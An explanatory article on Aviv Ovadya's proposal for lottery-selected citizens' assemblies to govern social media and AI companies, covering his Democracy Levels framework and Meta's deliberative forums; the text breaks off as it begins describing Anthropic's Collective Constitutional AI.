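# Platform democracy: Aviv Ovadya's proposal for citizens' assemblies to govern technology and AI companies

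## What did Ovadya propose, and why?

Platform democracy is a proposal for governing large technology companies. A lottery would pick a group of ordinary people, who would study a contested question, such as one about Facebook's rules, debate it with the help of neutral facilitators, and vote on what the company should do. The technologist Aviv Ovadya set out the idea in October 2021 in *Towards Platform Democracy*, a working paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, where he was a fellow. He was already known for warning in 2018 of an "infocalypse", in which synthetic media would blur truth and fiction badly enough to make the world ungovernable, as Casey Newton recalled in Platformer's *To build trust, platforms should try a little democracy*.

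Ovadya starts by asking who decides questions such as whether Facebook carries political advertising and what YouTube's recommendation engine rewards, which affect the speech of billions of people. At present chief executives and their staff decide, under pressure from governments. Ovadya distrusts both, because executives gain little by serving the public, while governments have partisan interests and some are authoritarian. Democratic governments often cannot act because their constitutions limit what they may do about speech or their legislatures are deadlocked. The people affected by the resulting censorship, misinformation or surveillance have almost no say. Under Ovadya's proposal, elected governments would still argue their case before the citizens' assembly, and he allows that they might convene assemblies themselves.

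### How a citizens' assembly works

Ovadya based his proposal on the citizens' assembly, which public authorities have used increasingly since about 2010, and called the corporate version a platform assembly. Organisers typically first invite a large number of people, then choose members by lot from those who accept, a method called sortition. They adjust the draw so that members roughly match the population's proportions by age, sex, region and similar traits. Organisers pay members for their time and ideally help with childcare, travel and internet access, because people with little time or money to spare would otherwise drop out.

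A learning phase of one to three weekends follows, in which members hear from experts and from groups with a stake in the outcome, and discuss the material in small groups. In the deliberation phase, which takes at least one more weekend, they weigh the options, develop proposals and vote on them. The hearings are public so that outsiders can follow the same evidence, but the small-group discussions are private. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, outlines a further step in which the authority that asked the question must answer each recommendation and give its reasons.

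Elected officials, by contrast, have campaigned for their office and usually want to keep it, which gives parties and lobbyists a way to influence them. Assembly members serve only until their work is done, so they have no seat to defend. A referendum puts a policy directly to the public, but people vote on a text that somebody else wrote, and most have studied it very little. Social scientists call this "rational ignorance", a term that appears in Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, because one vote among millions changes so little that learning about the issue is hardly worth the effort.

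The deliberative poll is more like a citizens' assembly. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised it in 1988. Researchers survey a random sample, bring its members together for a weekend with balanced briefing papers, competing experts and trained moderators, and then ask the original questions again. In one such poll, held across the European Union in 2009, the share of the sample who favoured doing everything possible against climate change, even if the economy suffered, rose from 49 to 61 per cent. The poll records participants' views on each question after deliberation, but they don't draft a joint text.

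In a footnote, Ovadya lists deliberative polls among the alternative names for very similar processes. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a 2020 survey of close to 300 exercises, treats them as a separate model. The distinction matters for a company because a poll answers only the questions on the questionnaire, while an assembly may make a recommendation the company never thought to ask about. (The forums Meta later held with Stanford were deliberative polls.) Both differ from the market research that companies already do. *What is the difference between deliberative processes and a focus group* (2026), from the AI & Democracy Foundation, which Ovadya founded and runs, explains that focus group participants rarely get balanced information or time to reason through trade-offs. The sponsor therefore learns what people think now, not what they would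 conclude after studying the matter.

Ovadya expects people to doubt that a random group can do this work. He responds with findings that the political theorist John Dryzek and colleagues had collected in *Science*. Structured deliberation had improved understanding between hostile communities in places such as Bosnia and Northern Ireland. Ordinary participants in the multilingual European event had met demanding standards of argument, and even groups of like-minded partisans had not drifted to extremes. These findings concern how participants deliberate, not whether outsiders accept the outcome or the sponsor acts on it. The experience up to then also came overwhelmingly from public bodies. An OECD (2023) database has since grown to more than 600 cases.

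### Two simpler remedies

Facebook had already tried letting everyone vote, an attempt Ovadya dismisses as "a useless failure". After users protested against a change to the site's terms in February 2009, the company opened its policies to comment and, in some cases, to a vote. According to *A Democracy called Facebook?*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, a proposal went to a vote once it had drawn 7,000 comments, and the result bound the company only if 30 per cent of active users took part.

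None of the three votes came near that figure. In April 2009 users chose between the old terms of service and a new version, and David Sarno reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) that 0.32 per cent of roughly 200 million users had voted. About three-quarters of them preferred the new terms, and Facebook waived the threshold and accepted the result, which it did not do again. The 30 per cent rule still applied in June 2012, as the company's vice-president Elliot Schrage reminded users in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (2012). Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) reported 342,632 votes that month from 900 million members, or 0.04 per cent. About 87 per cent of those voters rejected the company's proposals, according to Engelmann and colleagues, but Facebook adopted them.

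In November 2012 Facebook moved to abolish the votes. Schrage argued in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012) that the comment trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, and that Facebook had meanwhile become a listed company with over a billion users and regulators around the world to answer to. This proposal, too, went to a vote. Of the 668,872 people who took part, 589,141 wanted to keep the existing documents, but the result would have been binding only if more than 300 million had voted. Schrage announced the outcome in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) and said the changes would take effect that day.

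Facebook's user votes are weaker evidence against referendums in general than Ovadya supposes, because the company ran them badly. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 user comments from the final vote and found many people complaining that nobody had told them about it. Some found the notice afterwards in a spam folder. Facebook also did not use its tools for raising turnout, which had worked in an experiment on 61 million of its users during the 2010 congressional elections. Users could only accept or reject whole documents, not individual clauses.

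Better publicity would not have solved the underlying problem, though. Sarno estimated that a user needed an hour of eye-straining comparison just to find out what the first vote was about. One user among 200 million has no good reason to spend that hour, but a member of a hundred-person assembly does, especially if paid. An assembly also has no turnout quota to miss. But sortition would not stop a company from abolishing an assembly that exists only with its permission. Facebook wrote the rule that bound it, then repealed that rule within four years, over the objection of nearly nine in ten voters.

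The other simple remedy is to let users who dislike sensational or divisive content adjust their own feeds. Ovadya objects that few people touch such settings, and that those most likely to fall into extremism often seek out communities that encourage it. Better design might change this behaviour, but it would not answer his main objection, which is that people who filter out divisive content still live among neighbours who have not, and vote in the same elections. Because the harm reaches people whatever they choose for themselves, he thinks the choice has to be collective.

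One collective choice Ovadya had in mind was whether to have "bridging-based ranking", which he was promoting alongside platform democracy. The Belfer Center's seminar announcement, *Recommendations and Democracy*, describes it as recommendation systems that bridge divides. In the abstract of a later talk, *Towards Platform Democracy*, Ovadya (2022) named self-determination over whether to have such systems as one of his motives. He still supports individual settings, although someone has to choose the defaults. KGI's *Aviv Ovadya*, a profile from a Georgetown University institute, lists user choices and defaults among the remedies recommended in *Better Feeds*, a report he co-authored.

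### The example of political advertising

In the Belfer Center paper, Ovadya illustrates the proposal by working through one case, political advertisements on Facebook in the United States. He advises starting in a single country that the company knows well and that has one dominant language, and leaving global assemblies for later. The subject also suits an assembly because decisions about it depend more on values than on technical facts, and people disagree even about which ads count as political. Zuckerberg (2019), Facebook's chief executive, conceded in *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet* that deciding whether an ad is political "isn't always straightforward".

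In the example, Mark Zuckerberg first gives a fixed lump sum to an impartial organiser from Democracy R&D, an international network of people who run such assemblies. The money comes with a remit for the assembly to decide what types of political ads Facebook should allow in the country, and with what targeting options. The lump sum presumably protects the organiser from having to worry about the next instalment. But the company still writes the remit, and a narrow one can determine much of the outcome in advance. Ovadya suggests that a body like the Oversight Board, the expert panel that reviews Facebook's moderation decisions, could choose the issues instead.

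Next, before anyone knows the outcome, Zuckerberg states what Facebook will do with the assembly's recommendations. Ovadya proposes two promises, and Facebook may make either or both. The first is to carry out every recommendation that wins more than 70 per cent of the assembly's vote, except where local law forbids it. The second is to publish a detailed explanation whenever it declines a recommendation that won more than 50 per cent. Ovadya gives both percentages as examples and does not derive either.

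How much power a company gives up depends on which of the two promises it makes. If it makes only the second, it can still veto a proposal but must publicly explain why, which is roughly what the OECD already expects of any government that convenes an assembly. Making the first promise means giving up that veto. If Facebook made both, a proposal supported by 75 of 100 members would become policy, one supported by 60 would require Facebook to adopt it or explain publicly why not, and one supported by 45 would have no formal effect.

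One reason to set the binding threshold well above half is statistical. If 100 people are drawn at random from an evenly split population, at least 55 will favour a given side in nearly one draw out of five, but at least 70 will do so in fewer than one out of ten thousand. Real assemblies are messier, since members volunteer and then change their minds together, but a large majority is still much harder to attribute to chance in who was selected than a narrow one.

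Once the commitment is in place, the organiser invites leaders from Congress and the executive branch, civil society groups, academics and Facebook's own decision-makers who want to influence the result. They make their case to the assembly but cannot vote in it. The organiser then invites all Facebook users in the United States, and possibly also non-users affected by the ads, to join the pool of candidates. The lottery selects a representative body of about 100 people from this pool, again an illustrative number.

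The members go through the learning and deliberation phases. They may call witnesses the organiser did not think of, and they develop and amend proposals in small groups before the whole assembly votes on each one. Facebook then implements the proposals or responds to them, as it promised at the start. Ovadya thinks the process could take less than three months.

### Why a company would agree

Ovadya argues to executives that some decisions are not worth keeping for themselves. Whatever Facebook does about political ads will anger somebody powerful, and an angry politician can retaliate. In his 2022 talk abstract, he called such decisions "hot potato issues". A chief executive who hands one to an assembly can point to a "people's mandate" when critics would otherwise blame the company's own judgement.

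Zuckerberg had said things that fit this account. In the 2019 essay, he agreed with lawmakers who thought Facebook had too much power over speech. A year later, he wrote in the *Financial Times* article *Big Tech needs more regulation* that there is rarely a clear right answer and that it often matters as much that people feel a decision is legitimate. But the remedies he asked for were government regulation and an independent body to hear appeals. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who study internet policy, read the 2019 essay as a white flag: Facebook wanted governments to take over the burden and shield it from the controversy. Even if Zuckerberg did want to avoid blame, he might not have let a citizens' assembly of a hundred people make binding decisions for his company.

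Newton, who was sympathetic, wrote in Platformer that companies would take a risk by giving up control on a sensitive question. They would also have to pay for the exercise, though probably far less than the $130 million that Facebook had committed to the Oversight Board. But public distrust was already exposing platforms to investigations and hostile legislation. Ovadya told Newton in June 2022 that several major platforms were evaluating the approach and that early pilots had gone well, but he would not name the platforms, so readers at the time had only his account to rely on.

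*Why focus on deliberative processes?*, from Ovadya's AI & Democracy Foundation, gives a second reason for deliberation, besides companies' self-interest: politicians and chief executives should not decide matters in which they have dangerous conflicts of interest. The two reasons favour assemblies on different questions. Executives will most gladly give up decisions that bring them trouble and little revenue, and political advertising may well be one. Their conflict of interest is greatest on the decisions that bring in the most money, such as what a recommendation engine rewards, and they have the least reason to give those up. If companies delegate only out of self-interest, we would expect assemblies on the first kind of question and few on the second, although Ovadya lists both among the decisions that need a better decider.

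### Ireland, South Korea and France

Ovadya cites Ireland on abortion, South Korea on nuclear power and France on climate policy as proof that citizens' assemblies can handle real decisions. He writes in the Belfer Center paper that in each case a representative group of "hundreds of ordinary people" produced a broad mandate. But the Irish assembly had 99 ordinary members and the French one had 150, and the three governments treated the results very differently.

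Since 1983, Ireland's constitution had protected the life of the unborn equally with that of the mother, which ruled out nearly all abortions. In April 2017, 87 per cent of the assembly's voting members voted against keeping the clause as it was, and 64 per cent recommended making abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons. The assembly could only advise. A parliamentary committee examined its report, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the clause. By the end of the year parliament had legalised abortion on request up to twelve weeks. This is the most celebrated success in the field, but the assembly only helped prepare the question for the voters who decided it. A platform assembly on Ovadya's model would have no such public vote, and Facebook's record with ballots does not suggest an easy way to add one.

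South Korea comes closer to what he has in mind. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on scrapping two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In 2017 the government suspended the work and promised to respect a citizens' panel's verdict. After the 471 participants had studied the issue for about a month, 59.5 per cent wanted to finish the reactors, and 53.2 per cent wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. The government kept its promise and resumed construction, despite Moon's campaign position, and kept to its long-term plan of phasing out nuclear power. The exercise was closer to a deliberative poll than to an assembly, since participants answered repeated surveys on a question the government had set. It therefore supports Ovadya's idea of a prior commitment better than it supports the idea of citizens writing the policy.

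In France, citizens wrote the policy proposals themselves. President Emmanuel Macron convened the Citizens' Convention on Climate after a fuel tax set off the Yellow Vest protests. He asked its members how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way, and promised to pass their proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation. They delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three, including a tax on dividends, and accepted the rest in principle, but ministers and parliament then weakened or dropped many of them. When the members met for the last time, in February 2021, they gave the government's handling of their work an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Parliament passed a climate law that August that included some of the proposals. A planned referendum on putting climate protection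 into the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

All this had happened by the time Ovadya's paper came out in October 2021. He cites France for having used an assembly to develop climate policy but does not discuss what became of the proposals. Macron's "without filter" promise was unenforceable, and so would be Zuckerberg's 70 per cent promise in the second step of Ovadya's Facebook example, unless Facebook put it into a form that somebody else could enforce. But the public could see fairly quickly whether Facebook had kept its word on a single question about political ads, whereas a government can accept a list of 149 proposals and then drop items one at a time.

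## How does the proposal apply to AI companies?

Ovadya extended platform democracy to AI in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. He submitted *Platform Democracy Institutions* to the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was inviting the public to suggest projects. He mainly called for new organisations to test, certify and expand assemblies for social media platforms, but wrote that he was "especially excited" about also using assemblies to govern the AI systems of powerful corporations.

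By October 2023 AI had become Ovadya's main subject. In his *Journal of Democracy* essay *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023), he warned of two dystopias. Under "autocratic centralization", powerful corporations or authoritarian states alone control extraordinarily powerful AI systems. Under "ungovernable decentralization", everyone has unrestricted access to such systems, and some people use them to do massive, irreversible harm.

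A company that lets anyone download its model gives up sole control, but users can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take the release back. If the company keeps the model to itself, the safeguards hold better, but it alone decides what they are. Ovadya wants "democratic centralization and democratic decentralization." He does not define these terms, but he seems to mean that the public should decide which systems to keep under central control and which to distribute widely.

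### Assemblies to revise AI constitutions

Every general-purpose AI system has some default values, even if users can adjust much of its behaviour. A company may write these values down in an "AI constitution", a set of principles it uses to shape how its model behaves. In the essay, Ovadya suggests that a company such as OpenAI or Google, or several companies together, might convene a lottery-selected assembly every quarter and update the constitution according to the assembly's decisions.

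Holding assemblies on a regular schedule, rather than whenever a problem comes up, saves time because the organiser can recruit members in advance and settle the exact question just before they meet. Ovadya also mentions Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, where a small citizens' body chooses the questions and a larger one deliberates on them. An AI company that copied this model would no longer choose the questions itself.

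Quarterly assemblies would address only the first of his fears, and only inside the companies that held them. A constitution does not bind someone who downloads a different model and strips out its safeguards. Ovadya's answer to that danger is global agreements, such as a rule that developers must train AI systems not to help anyone make chemical or biological weapons. He suggests that the United Nations could convene assemblies to look for common ground. He saw AI companies' interest as a sign of momentum, citing an OpenAI grant programme for democratic experiments, and disclosed that he was advising it.

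### Control of AI and access to it

Companies often mean something else when they talk about "democratising AI". Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found four meanings in circulation:

- **Use:** making AI easy for anyone to use, as in Microsoft's plan to build it into every application.
- **Development:** letting more people help to build AI. More than 1,000 volunteers, for instance, worked on the language model BLOOM.
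- **Profits:** spreading the money that AI earns. Under one proposal, the "Windfall Clause", a firm would bind itself to donate part of its profits if they ever reached a substantial fraction of world output, such as 1 per cent.
- **Governance:** giving the people whom AI affects an influence over how companies and governments develop, share and use it.

Ovadya's assemblies are a way to democratize the governance of AI. The other meanings of "democratizing AI" are all about access, which can conflict with what the public wants. For example, an AI tool for discovering drugs is useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, but someone else could use it to design toxins. If an assembly voted to restrict the tool to licensed laboratories, its governance would become more democratic and its use less so, though patients could still get the resulting medicines.

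Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, justified giving away the company's image generator by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues note that he did not say who should make such a high-stakes decision, or how. They argue that governance takes precedence over the other meanings of "democratising AI" because wider access is worth having only if it serves the interests and values of the people affected. Democratic governance works only if people accept the decision-making process as fair, which is hard to achieve when a company convenes the assembly and may ignore its conclusions.

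### The Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2025), a position paper by Ovadya, Redman and colleagues for the International Conference on Machine Learning, is about how much an assembly may decide. It sets out six Democracy Levels, partly inspired by the levels engineers use to describe how far a car drives itself. Each level marks how much decision-making power has moved from a "unilateral authority", which can decide without anyone else's approval, to a democratic system. The authority may be a government, but in the table below it is an AI company that needs rules on how its AI may persuade people.

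| Level | Who holds the power | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company decides alone. | The company writes the rules. |
| L1 | A democratic process informs the company, which chooses when to hold it and what to ask. | An assembly makes recommendations. The company interprets them and writes the rules. |
| L2 | The process produces a fully specified decision, which takes effect by default. The company can amend or veto it only by a procedure or criteria that it set beforehand. | The assembly writes the actual rules, and they apply unless the company amends or vetoes them in this way. |
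| L3 | The decision binds the company, as long as it is feasible and within the remit. | The assembly's rules apply as written, unless a pre-established procedure finds them infeasible. |
| L4 | The company commits itself in advance to start a binding process whenever a certain condition arises. | An assembly meets whenever the company is about to deploy a new model, and its rules are binding. |
| L5 | A system of democratic bodies, with checks and balances, also decides when and how to use such processes. | Democratic bodies decide what should trigger a revision of the rules, and how. |

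Suppose the assembly wants to ban a company's chatbot from trying to change how users vote, and the company would rather allow it. At L1, the company can ignore the assembly's decision. At L2, it must impose the ban unless it can use its veto, so much depends on how broadly it has defined the grounds for a veto. A company that may veto anything "contrary to its commercial interests" is little more bound by the assembly than it would be at L1.

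At L3 the company no longer has a veto, but it can still avoid the ban by never holding an assembly on the subject. L4 prevents this by making the assembly automatic. The company still chooses the condition that triggers it, however, and if that condition is a new model, the company might describe a major change as an update to an old one. It loses control of the trigger only at L5.

The scale also helps compare Ovadya's earlier proposals. His hypothetical Facebook assembly would be at L3 if the company made an irrevocable promise to carry out any proposal that won more than 70 per cent of the vote. If Facebook promised only to explain its refusals, the assembly would remain at L1, because no proposal would take effect by default. The quarterly assemblies in the 2023 essay would reach L4 if the company committed to both the schedule and the results, but Ovadya did not say in the essay whether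 the company could reject a revision.

A company can use different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues give the example of an AI company whose release decisions are at L2 while decisions about its model's written principles are at L4. A company could also make a decision binding for only two years, or only until a model passes a particular benchmark. These options make a first step less frightening for executives, but they also mean that a company's highest level is not very informative unless we know which decisions it covers.

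### When more power makes things worse

A higher level is not always better. If an assembly knows too little about its subject, or does not represent the people affected, binding a company to its verdict may do more harm than ignoring it. For example, the assembly on persuasion might ban chatbots from trying to change a user's habits without having heard from anyone who uses chatbots to help smokers quit. At L1 the company can spot the mistake and drop the idea, but at L3 it must enforce the ban, because the exception for infeasible rules does not cover feasible but bad ones. Ovadya and colleagues expect such failures to cause a backlash, which would presumably make it harder to hold the next assembly.

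They therefore assess a democratic system on thirteen "dimensions" as well as its level. The dimensions fall into three groups. Process quality covers whether the assembly is representative, informed and deliberative, whether its decisions are substantive enough to act on, whether it can withstand manipulation, and whether outsiders can understand and check what it did. Delegation covers whether the company commits itself to the outcome, fits the process into its operations, and is technically and legally able to bind itself. Trust covers whether the public knows about the process and is willing to take part, whether the public and powerful interests accept it as legitimate, and whether watchdogs can hold the company to its promises.

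Weakness in one group can undo strength in another. A well-run assembly achieves little if the company has no legal way to commit to its decisions, and a company that does commit needs an assembly good enough to justify doing so. The framework separates process quality from delegation because an outside organisation can run the assembly for the company. Using an outside organisation makes fraud harder, and other companies can benefit when it improves its methods.

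The framework records all this in a "Democratic System Card", a set of questions on each dimension that ends with a judgement of how much power the system can safely hold. One sample card describes an imaginary assembly of 100 British citizens who spend 60 hours considering how the UK should address the risks of AI persuasion. The assembly does well on information and deliberation, but the organisers frame the agenda at the start, many small groups have no member in the assembly, and few people outside have heard of it. Civil servants would also have to interpret its recommendations before anyone could carry them out. That alone keeps it at L1, because L2 requires a decision that the government can implement as it stands.

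The cards use written answers, not scores, and there is no rule for how representative or informed an assembly must be before it can move up a level, so whoever fills in the card must decide. A company that wanted to keep its power could always judge that its assembly wasn't ready to move up.

### The Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board shows why the level alone can mislead. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom then worked at Meta, place the board's rulings on individual posts at L4 because it regularly makes decisions that bind the company. Its opinions on broader policies are at L1 because Meta may decline to follow them. The board therefore has less power over policies than over individual posts, even though more is at stake in a policy, which affects everyone who uses the platform.

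Meta did not design its Oversight Board to represent the public, so the board's L4 rating reflects how much binding power Meta has given it, not whether it is democratic. Meta intended its later Community Forums to be representative, but they rate only L1 because they informed the company's decisions without binding it.

### Which decisions should a company share?

The framework does not settle which decisions belong with an assembly. But Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for sharing a decision when it has harms or benefits for third parties that do not fall on the company, when the people affected cannot easily or reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of a democratic process.

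One of their examples is the safety threshold that an increasingly capable model must meet before its release. This fits all three conditions well. If criminals used the model to attack a hospital's computers, patients would suffer even if they had never used AI, and they could not have opted out of the model's release. The harm could be serious enough to justify even an expensive assembly.

The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Frequently asked questions* distinguishes normative questions, such as how to proceed when there are fundamental trade-offs, from empirical ones, such as what an intervention will do, though the foundation concedes that nobody can fully separate the two. Under that division, specialists would test a model and estimate how likely it is to help an attacker, and an assembly of ordinary people would decide how much of that risk is acceptable in return for the model's benefits.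 The assembly would have to decide well before the launch, because a company under competitive pressure is unlikely to hold back a finished model while an assembly learns the subject.

Another of their examples is a significant change to the behaviour of a model that many people depend on, economically or emotionally. A company might want to make a popular chatbot less affectionate, for instance. The case for an assembly is weaker here because most of the effects fall on the company's own users, although their families and friends may feel some of them too. Users can leave, but they would still lose the old chatbot, and Ovadya and colleagues point out that moving between AI systems is often difficult. Whether the stakes justify an assembly depends on how many people rely on the chatbot and how badly the change would hurt them.

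A simpler solution is to let each user choose how affectionate the chatbot should be. Ovadya and colleagues agree that individuals would ideally make most decisions about their own use of AI. They make exceptions where those decisions affect other people, a concern Ovadya had raised about social media feeds, and where people's choices in the moment differ greatly from what they would want on reflection. For example, a lonely user might keep choosing the most affectionate setting and regret it later. An assembly could therefore usefully set the default and the limits, even if users decided the rest.

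The framework includes a questionnaire, the Levels Decision Tool, to help a company choose a level. Strong public interest, or a conflict among powerful groups that stops the company from acting, points to a higher level, while clear existing law or the need for an emergency response points to a lower one. Several questions are about the company's own interests, such as whether it risks antitrust action if its power looks too concentrated.

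Release thresholds raise the same conflict of interest as recommendation engines. The moral case for sharing the decision is strong, but a delay could cost the company a lot of money. Ovadya and colleagues reply that, for several critical kinds of decision, democratic processes would cost companies much less than late compliance with regulation, a forced break-up or the loss of public trust. They offer no figures, and the comparison gives executives a reason to act only if they believe that one of those things will otherwise happen.

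### The AI & Democracy Foundation in 2026

Ovadya now pursues this programme through the AI & Democracy Foundation, a Californian non-profit. According to its *About* page, the foundation works on strategy, on building up the supply of democratic processes, and on creating demand for them among people in power. It mainly advises AI companies and governments on where they need an assembly and puts them in touch with organisers, rather than running assemblies itself.

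The foundation has turned the questions on the system cards into a research agenda, the Democratic Capabilities Gap Map. According to The Living Library's *The Democratic Capabilities Gap Map*, it lists the tools and research still missing under each dimension, so that funders and researchers can see what to work on. The foundation and DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, also coordinate a network of people who build or study technology for deliberation. The network launched in September 2025 and met again in February 2026 to compare practical experience. DemocracyNext's *The Deliberation & Technology (DelibTech) Network* (2026) lists 44 members, including one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute. Members join as individuals, so their membership does not commit their employers to anything.

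The foundation's most ambitious demand-side aim for AI companies, set out in *Who do you work with and how do you work with them?* (2026), is to help them over time to develop "irrevocable governance commitments" that make high-stakes decisions conditional on democratic participation. A company might promise, for example, not to release a model above a certain capability level until an assembly had considered it. If the assembly's decision were also binding, this would be L4 on the scale. An "irrevocable" commitment goes further than L4 requires, because L4 calls for a commitment in advance but not a permanent one. A company can repeal an ordinary commitment, as Facebook did with its voting rule.

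## What happened when technology companies tried it?

No major technology company has publicly agreed to let a lottery-selected assembly make a binding decision. But since 2022, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have asked groups of ordinary people how their products should behave, and some of the answers have had an effect. Meta has done the most, and its trials most resemble Ovadya's proposal.

### Misleading posts about climate change

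Meta began in early 2022 with the contentious question of what, if anything, it should do about Facebook posts that cast doubt on climate science without making any claim that a fact-checker could prove false. In Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* (2022), Casey Newton imagined a popular user who asks in winter why it is cold outside if climate change is real.

Meta hired a consultancy, the Behavioural Insights Team, to run three online assemblies. Meta's *Our Community Forum on Climate Misinformation* (2026) reports that 257 Facebook users from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States took part. Over three days they heard from experts on climate misinformation, free expression and Meta's existing policies, talked in small groups, and voted on four options for posts containing climate misinformation: informing users, for example with a warning or a label;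 reducing the posts' spread; prohibiting them; or doing nothing.

All three assemblies put informing users first. Members generally opposed reducing the posts' spread, because they thought this would stifle discussion of the subject. The consultancy had given a different impression a month earlier, when its first announcement said the assemblies wanted Meta "to curb the spread of problematic climate content".

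The Behavioural Insights Team acknowledged that some members had trouble telling misleading posts from false ones, and that the organisers had not told members how well each option was likely to work. The second weakness is more serious, since people might be less keen on warning labels if they learned that labels change few minds.

Meta had made no public promise about the result. In September 2022 it told Platformer that the groups had reached a similar consensus and that staff working on a policy update were considering it, but it would not say what the groups had decided. The consultancy published the outcome the next month, along with Meta's account of its response. Meta said it was working with researchers to teach users about the common tricks used to spread climate myths, and had launched a tool for attaching trustworthy climate information to a comment. It was also expanding its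 Climate Science Center and had published a web page about its policy.

All of this fits the winning option. But the consultancy described these as "ongoing efforts", so Meta might have done the same without asking anyone. The list also didn't include a label on the misleading posts themselves, which was one of the examples in the option members voted for.

### Bullying in the metaverse

The next exercise was about 25 times as large. It concerned the metaverse (shared virtual-reality worlds such as Meta's Horizon Worlds), especially private "members-only" spaces, where nobody from the company may be watching. Harris (2022), in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums*, told participants that their recommendations would be non-binding, but that Meta would release the results, respond to them and explain any actions it took.

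In December 2022, more than 6,300 people from 32 countries, speaking 23 languages, took part in a deliberative poll, deliberating online for a weekend and rating 56 proposals written in advance. A control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without deliberating. The table gives some of the participants' answers about members-only spaces, as reported in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®*. All but the first concern spaces with repeated bullying or harassment.

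| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Give platform owners access to video of members-only spaces | 59% | 71% |
| Notify users when they enter the space | 76% | 85% |
| Make its creator take a course in moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Make the space less visible | 53% | 63% |
| Stop its creator from making money from it | 49% | 54% |
| Stop its creator from inviting more people | 43% | 49% |
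| Ban its creator from making more such spaces | 38% | 45% |
| Remove the space | 39% | 43% |

Support for all of these measures rose. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab concluded that participants had declined to endorse the more severe punishments, although a narrow majority ended up supporting one of them, cutting off a creator's earnings. If Meta had promised, as in Ovadya's Facebook example, to adopt any proposal that won more than 70 per cent support, the top three in the table would have become policy.

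Meta instead reports offering a tool called mute assist, which detects speech automatically, to people who build worlds in Horizon. In a list of its forums updated in June 2026, Meta credits this one with "a direct role" in that decision. Mute assist works in public worlds. The forum also discussed these, but its main question was about members-only spaces. Meta's separate page on the forum, from March 2026, lists no actions and calls the forum a pilot "to establish proof of concept". At the time of the forum, 79 per cent of participants were confident that Meta would take their views seriously.

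Meta had started its trials independently of Ovadya, but he informally advised its governance staff and then observed this forum, without accepting payment. In a July 2023 article for *Wired*, he wrote that the forum had shown such a process was possible across dozens of countries. He saw no evidence of Meta employees trying to force a result, and Stanford reported the findings directly, as the company had agreed. But he thought participants would need more power for the process to be truly democratic, and that more of it should happen in public. Ovadya had spent years urging companies to try this and had good reason to be pleased with it, which gives his criticism some weight.

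Twitter had been preparing a pilot as well. It stalled in 2022, the year Elon Musk bought the company.

### What a chatbot may remember

Meta's forum of October 2023 was about chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend considering 38 proposals on questions such as whether chatbots should be as humanlike as possible and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them.

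To estimate the effect of deliberation, the researchers subtracted the change in a control group's average rating of a proposal from the change in participants' average rating. The control group had 1,108 members across the four countries. One proposal would have let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. In Brazil, participants' support for it fell by 1.06 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the control group's rose by about 0.09, so the estimated effect was a fall of about 1.15 points.

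Few effects were that large. Out of 36 such comparisons in each country, eleven were statistically significant in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. If deliberation had no effect, chance would still produce about two significant results per country. On most of these questions, an ordinary survey would have given Meta much the same answer for less money, though Chang and colleagues rightly argue that an opinion people still hold after a weekend of counterarguments is worth knowing, even if it hasn't changed.

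Meta described the results more favourably. Broxmeyer wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that most people would let chatbots use past conversations as long as users were informed, and that agreement "rose as a result of the deliberations". In Stanford's figures, the share in favour rose in Spain and the United States but slipped in Brazil and Germany. American participants' average rating changed no more than the control group's, so there is good evidence that deliberation raised support only in Spain.

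Participants preferred a stricter version in which users could also see and delete their chat history. Support for it rose in all four countries, to between 78 and 88 per cent, and rose significantly more than in the control group everywhere except Germany. Broxmeyer mentions in general terms that people wanted transparency and control, but leaves this proposal out of the key findings.

A reporter from Democracy Technologies, which covers digital participation, sat in on some of the sessions. Software ran the discussions without a human moderator and gave each speaker up to 45 seconds. Many participants didn't realise they could finish early, so the groups spent a lot of time in silence. People were mostly enthusiastic, but some were unsure why Meta was consulting them or what would happen to their answers. Meta had not agreed to any particular follow-up. Its generative AI and governance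 teams had chosen the topics with Stanford.

When the results came out in April 2024, Meta said only that its teams were reviewing them to help plan future work. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI in most countries to choose which ads they see. It notified them beforehand but did not let them opt out. The forum had not ruled this out, because the proposals on past conversations were about giving users "the best user experience" and did not mention advertising.

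### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further than Meta by training a model on public input. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that uses the term "alignment assemblies" for processes that gather public input on AI. They called the experiment Collective Constitutional AI.

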